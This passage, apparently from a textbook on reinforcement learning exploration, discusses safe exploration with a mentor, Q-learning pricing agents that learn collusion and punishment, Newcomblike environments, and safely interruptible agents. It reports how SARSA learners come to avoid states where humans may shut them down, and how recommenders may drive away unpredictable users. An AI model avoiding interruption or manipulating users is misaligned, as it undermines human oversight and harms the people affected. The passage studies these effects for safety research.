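The guarantee requires a mentor who avoids disasters, a prior that gives some probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and a bounded horizon. Under these conditions, Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the rest of its behaviour may not be. If Mentee wrongly believes that Leap is profitable, it can leap while trying to maximise reward. The guarantee is also relative to whatever situation Mentee ends up in, so Mentee would satisfy it even after being destroyed.

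Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10 × 10 gridworld. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 reward at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents had no mentor and tended to explore until they fell into a trap. The comparison therefore shows the value of access to someone who knows where the traps are, but provides little evidence on whether Mentee's rule for deferring is better than other rules.

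A mentor can provide a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Kosoy on finite MDPs in which the agent takes an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same state. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. The agent cannot use this rule in general environments, where it may never see the same situation twice.

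A mentor could instead veto dangerous actions, which would interfere less with an agent that is already doing well. But a human mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent attempts it. For general environments, every guarantee Cohen and colleagues knew of that was stronger than matching a mentor's performance also led the agent to be destroyed or incapacitated.

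## Environments that respond to how the agent explores

In an MDP, the reward and the next state depend on the action the agent takes, not on how likely the agent was to take it. In the Safe/Risky example, the value of Risky fell as ε rose, but only because the agent made more mistakes later in the episode. The reward for each action stayed the same. If people or programs respond to the agent's policy, the rewards can also change with ε, and there may be no fixed Q-function to learn.

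### Several learners at once

Suppose two shops each choose a high or a low price every day. If both choose high, each earns 10, and if both choose low, each earns 5. If they choose differently, the cheaper shop earns 15 and the other earns nothing. For the first shop, the rival is part of the environment. The table shows what the first shop earns on average from each price when the rival is ε-greedy.

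| Rival's preferred price | Rival's ε | High price earns | Low price earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| High | 0.1 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

As the rival's ε falls from 1 to 0.1, the correct value of the high price rises to 9.5 or drops to 0.5. The direction depends on what the rival learns, which depends on the first shop's prices, so it can't be predicted from the rival's schedule alone. Q-learning's convergence theorem assumes fixed rewards and transition probabilities, so it does not apply here, even if both schedules satisfy GLIE.

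In a single round, the low price is better whatever the rival does. But if the shops remember earlier prices, each can respond to the other's price cuts by cutting its own prices, so keeping prices high may be better in the long run.

### Pricing algorithms that stop exploring

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learners discover such strategies by themselves. In their main simulations, two firms choose among 15 prices, and each sees both firms' prices from the previous period. This gives 225 states and 3,375 state-action pairs. The discount factor is 0.95, and both firms explore with

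ε = e^(−βt).

Like any exponential decay, this schedule does not satisfy GLIE. With the main setting of β = 0.000004, each firm makes about 250,000 random draws, enough to update each table entry about 20 times.

They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither firm's greedy strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, but only when exploration had almost ended. With β = 0.00001, they took 850,000 periods on average, by which time ε is about 0.0002. Until then, each firm's experiments kept changing the other's environment. (The paper puts ε at 14 per cent after 100,000 periods with this β, but its formula gives 37 per cent.)

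The firms almost always ended up charging more than the competitive prices, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 at competitive prices to 1 for a perfect cartel. The average was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination of step size and β they tried, and 0.85 in the main setting. The average fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

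They then forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. If both firms had been charging 1.78, the other firm cut its own price by about 13 per cent in response, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the deviating firm's discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 or 4 per cent.

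Exploration probably influenced the form of these punishments. Economic models of collusion often use a "grim trigger", in which one price cut ends cooperation for good, but the algorithms never learned this strategy. Calvano and colleagues explain that because both firms were experimenting, one would soon cut its price by accident, which under a grim trigger would start a long price war. Cooperation could survive the exploration phase only if it resumed after such accidents.

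### Collusion or too little exploration

High prices don't prove that the firms have learned to punish price cuts, because prices may stay high simply because neither firm discovers that it could gain by cutting them. Suppose two shops have no memory and both prefer the high price. Each estimates that the high price earns 10 and the low price earns 7, because it mostly tried the low price when its rival was also charging a low price. A price cut would now earn 15. With a step size of 0.15 and no weight on future reward, three cuts would raise the estimate from 7 to 8.2, 9.2 and then 10.1, and the shop would switch. But with β = 0.00001, a shop that has reached period 1,100,000 will on average try the low price at random less than once more.

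*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can lock in high prices once experimentation ends. The proof covers any number of firms and any finite set of prices, and gives a lower bound on the probability of this outcome. The paper also cites Abada and Lambin, who argued in 2023 that apparent collusion between Q-learners results from imperfect exploration, not from sophisticated algorithms. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the pricing algorithm works and doubted that it posed an immediate threat to competition.

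Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. As *Learning to Charge More* describes the distinction, genuine collusion relies on rewards and punishments, while in spurious collusion the algorithms merely fail to find a profitable price cut.

Their 2020 experiments give several reasons to think the collusion was mostly genuine. When firms had no memory and so could not punish each other, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Making the firms short-sighted had a similar effect, and the profit measure fell to 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. In the main setting, both firms' final strategies were best responses to each other in about half the sessions, and the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2 per cent. If too little exploration had caused the high prices, slower exploration schedules should also have lowered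 them. But profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the step size small, though taking either too far reduced them.

The evidence is weaker for situations the firms rarely met. Their strategies were very rarely optimal from every possible pair of previous prices, which is unsurprising because each table entry received only about 20 random updates. Both firms had also stopped exploring, so these tests do not show whether the same strategies would survive if one firm kept experimenting.

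Persistent exploration may well prevent collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites 2024 work in which Q-learners with a large enough ε did not collude, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a theoretical bound on how much exploration is compatible with collusion. If ε stays at 0.3, a firm picks a random price in 30% of periods, which makes it hard for its rival to maintain cooperation. These findings are consistent with the high prices that Calvano and colleagues observed, because the firms in their study explore a great deal but eventually stop, so random choices do not disrupt the final prices. Whether firms keep exploring may therefore matter more than how much they explore in total.

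The distinction between genuine and spurious collusion matters less to customers, who pay the high prices either way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes this argument from earlier work. It also notes that most of these experiments use Q-learning, and that there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices.

### Environments that predict the agent

An environment can also respond to the agent's policy without learning anything. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its designers test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, and other drivers don't know which style the car is using. Careful driving may look better in the test. But if the designers then make every car drive carefully, other drivers may cut in front, knowing it is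 safe, and careful driving becomes much slower.

A Newcomblike decision process models environments that respond to how the agent explores. Its rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy as well as the state and the action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in decision theory in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take only that box.

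In their version, the large prize is 10 and the small one 5, and the probability that the opaque box is full equals p, the agent's probability of taking one box. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. These are the payoffs from the pricing example when the rival copies the agent's policy. Taking both boxes is always better by 5 for a given policy, but the agent's average reward is

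p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when it always takes one box.

An ε-greedy agent that prefers both boxes takes one box with probability ε/2, so its average reward is 5 + 2.5ε. As ε falls from 1 to 0, this average falls from 7.5 to 5, even though the agent chooses the action with the higher estimate more often. Exploration normally lowers an agent's short-run reward, but here it raises the reward because the predictor takes exploration into account.

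Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected value, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of the 10 from taking one box. The theorem assumes that the agent becomes greedy in the limit and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Under these assumptions, the agent cannot settle on a policy that still takes an action worse than some alternative. With enough exploration, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and it would abandon the worse action.

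If the agent stops exploring, this argument applies only to the actions it keeps taking. An agent that takes one box and has a low estimate for taking both may keep taking one box indefinitely and earn 10. Similarly, the shops in the pricing example could earn more because they stopped exploring before they discovered the gain from a price cut.

### When no policy is stable

If rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the agent may be unable to reach it. In another thought experiment, Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo. Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

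An ε-greedy agent cannot settle on this policy as ε falls to zero. If it prefers Damascus and ε is 0.1, Damascus earns only 0.5 on average, while Aleppo earns 9.5. The agent's estimate for Aleppo eventually overtakes its estimate for Damascus, so it switches its preference, and the payoffs switch too. Its average reward is about 0.95 whichever city it prefers, and falls to zero as ε does. With constant ε = 1, it would average 5.

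A Boltzmann agent can do better because it can mix actions whose estimates are almost equal. Bell and colleagues tested this in a version where going to Aleppo still earns 5 if Death is there. The best policy goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which makes both cities worth 6.67. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent goes to Aleppo with this probability when its estimates differ by only 0.07. In simulations with thousands of runs for each cooling rate, the agent reliably approached the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

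Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. They prove that a Boltzmann agent almost surely never converges on this problem, because its expected updates push it away from that policy when it gets close.

Even the long-run frequencies of the actions may not settle. In one example, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same action probabilities, and a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In simulations with ε = 0.01, the agent repeatedly switched its preferred action, at longer and longer intervals. Its estimates were averages of all past rewards, so each new switch required more evidence. Bell and colleagues believe that the frequencies never converge in this game, but have not proved it.

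An alternative is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of actions. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box would then have a value of 10 and always taking both a value of 5. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Bell and colleagues' result to motivate this approach. It implements an agent that plans for the worst case among the environments it considers possible, but only for small, single-state problems.

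### Short-sighted learners and their own past actions

An agent's policy can affect its estimates even if nothing in the environment predicts that policy. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learners that change their own future inputs. A recommendation system, for example, can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Its designers may want only better predictions. One way to discourage the system from driving users away is to make it myopic, so that it maximises only its immediate reward.

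They tested this approach in a game where the agent cooperates or defects at each step, and its previous action affects its current reward:

| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defect | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but reduces the next reward by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore defect. The agent doesn't observe its previous action, so it has just one estimate for each choice.

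Q-learning with γ = 0 and ε = 0.1 mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behaviour. According to the appendix, however, the experimenters had set the previous action to "cooperate" and given the agent one artificial memory in which it defected after defecting and earned −0.5. Without this kind of initialisation, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows only that a myopic Q-learner can end up cooperating.

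This happens because the agent averages rewards from periods when it followed different policies. While it prefers to cooperate, its previous action was usually "cooperate" too, so cooperating earns −0.05 on average and defecting earns 0.45. While it prefers to defect, cooperating earns −0.95 on average and defecting earns −0.45. Defecting is better by 0.5 in both periods, but most of the agent's data on cooperating comes from the first period and most of its data on defecting from the second. If the two periods are equally long, the combined averages are about −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting, so cooperating looks better.

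If cooperation is the agent's preferred action about 94 per cent of the time, the two averages are equal at about −0.05 (ignoring the first step after each switch). This is close to the −0.07 that Krueger and colleagues report for both estimates in the cooperative runs. When the agent starts to prefer defecting, the average for defection soon drops and the agent switches back. A fixed ε-greedy policy would not produce this effect, because its current action would be independent of its previous one. Here, successive actions are correlated because the policy changes, even though ε is constant.

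Adding a second learning process can also reveal the long-term incentive. In population-based training, many agents learn in parallel, and copies of the best performers regularly replace the worst. Krueger and colleagues found that myopic policy-gradient agents almost always defected when trained alone, but often cooperated in large populations with frequent replacement. Selection can favour agents that benefit from their earlier cooperation, even though each agent's learning rule ignores future rewards.

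Their remedy is to rotate the agents among copies of the environment, so that each agent's actions affect another agent's next reward. With this change, none of the Q-learning runs ended in mostly cooperative behaviour, and cooperation in the populations fell to near its original level. But rotation did not help in their simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made users' interests change faster. They suggest that the copies become too different for the same behaviour to be best in all of them.

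### Interruptions

A person who interrupts an agent can also influence what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it back in. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it may come to prefer sorting, even though its designers want it to fetch boxes.

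"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of a feature of the environment. When someone presses an interrupt button, a separate rule chooses the agent's actions with probability θ, which rises towards 1 during training. The aim is for the agent's own policy to become optimal for a world without interruptions.

Interruptions change only a tabular Q-learning agent's behaviour policy, so they do not affect the values it converges to, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

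SARSA's limit does depend on the behaviour policy, so its estimates include the effect of interruptions. In Orseau and Armstrong's example with γ = 0.5, action a earns 1 and leads to a state where interruptions occur. Action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 2 and always taking b is worth 1.8. If an interruption in the second state forces the agent to take an action that earns 0, and θ is at least 0.5, then starting with a is worth at most

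1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75.

SARSA therefore learns to take b and avoid the state where someone might interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe-SARSA, which draws the next action in the update from the policy the agent would follow without interruptions, even if the agent actually takes a different action. The estimates then converge to the usual optimal values.

### Matching the two schedules

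Both guarantees require the agent to keep exploring, but an interrupted agent can't choose its own exploratory actions. If the interruption rule never takes a particular action, and someone presses the button on every visit to a state, the agent takes that action by random draw with probability

ε(1 − θ)/m,

where m is the number of actions. If ε and 1 − θ both fall as 1/n(s), their product falls as 1/n(s)² and has a finite sum. The agent may then stop trying the action, although ε = 1/n(s) would be slow enough without interruptions.

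Orseau and Armstrong let the exploration rate ε and the probability of not being interrupted, 1 − θ, both fall as 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s. Their product therefore falls as 1/n(s) and has an infinite sum. After 10,000 visits, with both constants set to 1, ε is 0.01 and θ is 0.99. The agent has made about ten uninterrupted random draws in that state, compared with about 200 without interruptions.

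They also give a schedule based on the total number of steps, t, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. This works however many exploratory moves the agent needs to reach a state, because the sum of any power of 1/log t is infinite. However, ε and θ change very slowly. With c and c′ set to 1 and natural logarithms, ε is still 0.07 after a million steps, and pressing the button still has no effect 7 per cent of the time.

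The same trade-off arises in more general environments. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/t. Orseau and Armstrong increase this to the order of 1/√t, which lets θ rise as 1 − 1/log t instead of 1 − 1/log log t. After a million steps, the button then works about 93 per cent of the time instead of 62 per cent.

This is a serious limitation if an interruption is meant to prevent an accident. Early in training, when the agent is most likely to make dangerous mistakes, the button must sometimes fail so that the agent can keep exploring. A button that always works is safer in the moment, but it can prevent the agent from learning the best policy.

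The result for Q-learning also depends on storing its estimates in a table, because when estimates share weights, the behaviour policy can affect the values they converge to. With several learners, interrupting one changes the rewards and transitions that the others experience, so their Q-learning targets depend on the interruptions even if nobody interrupts them directly.
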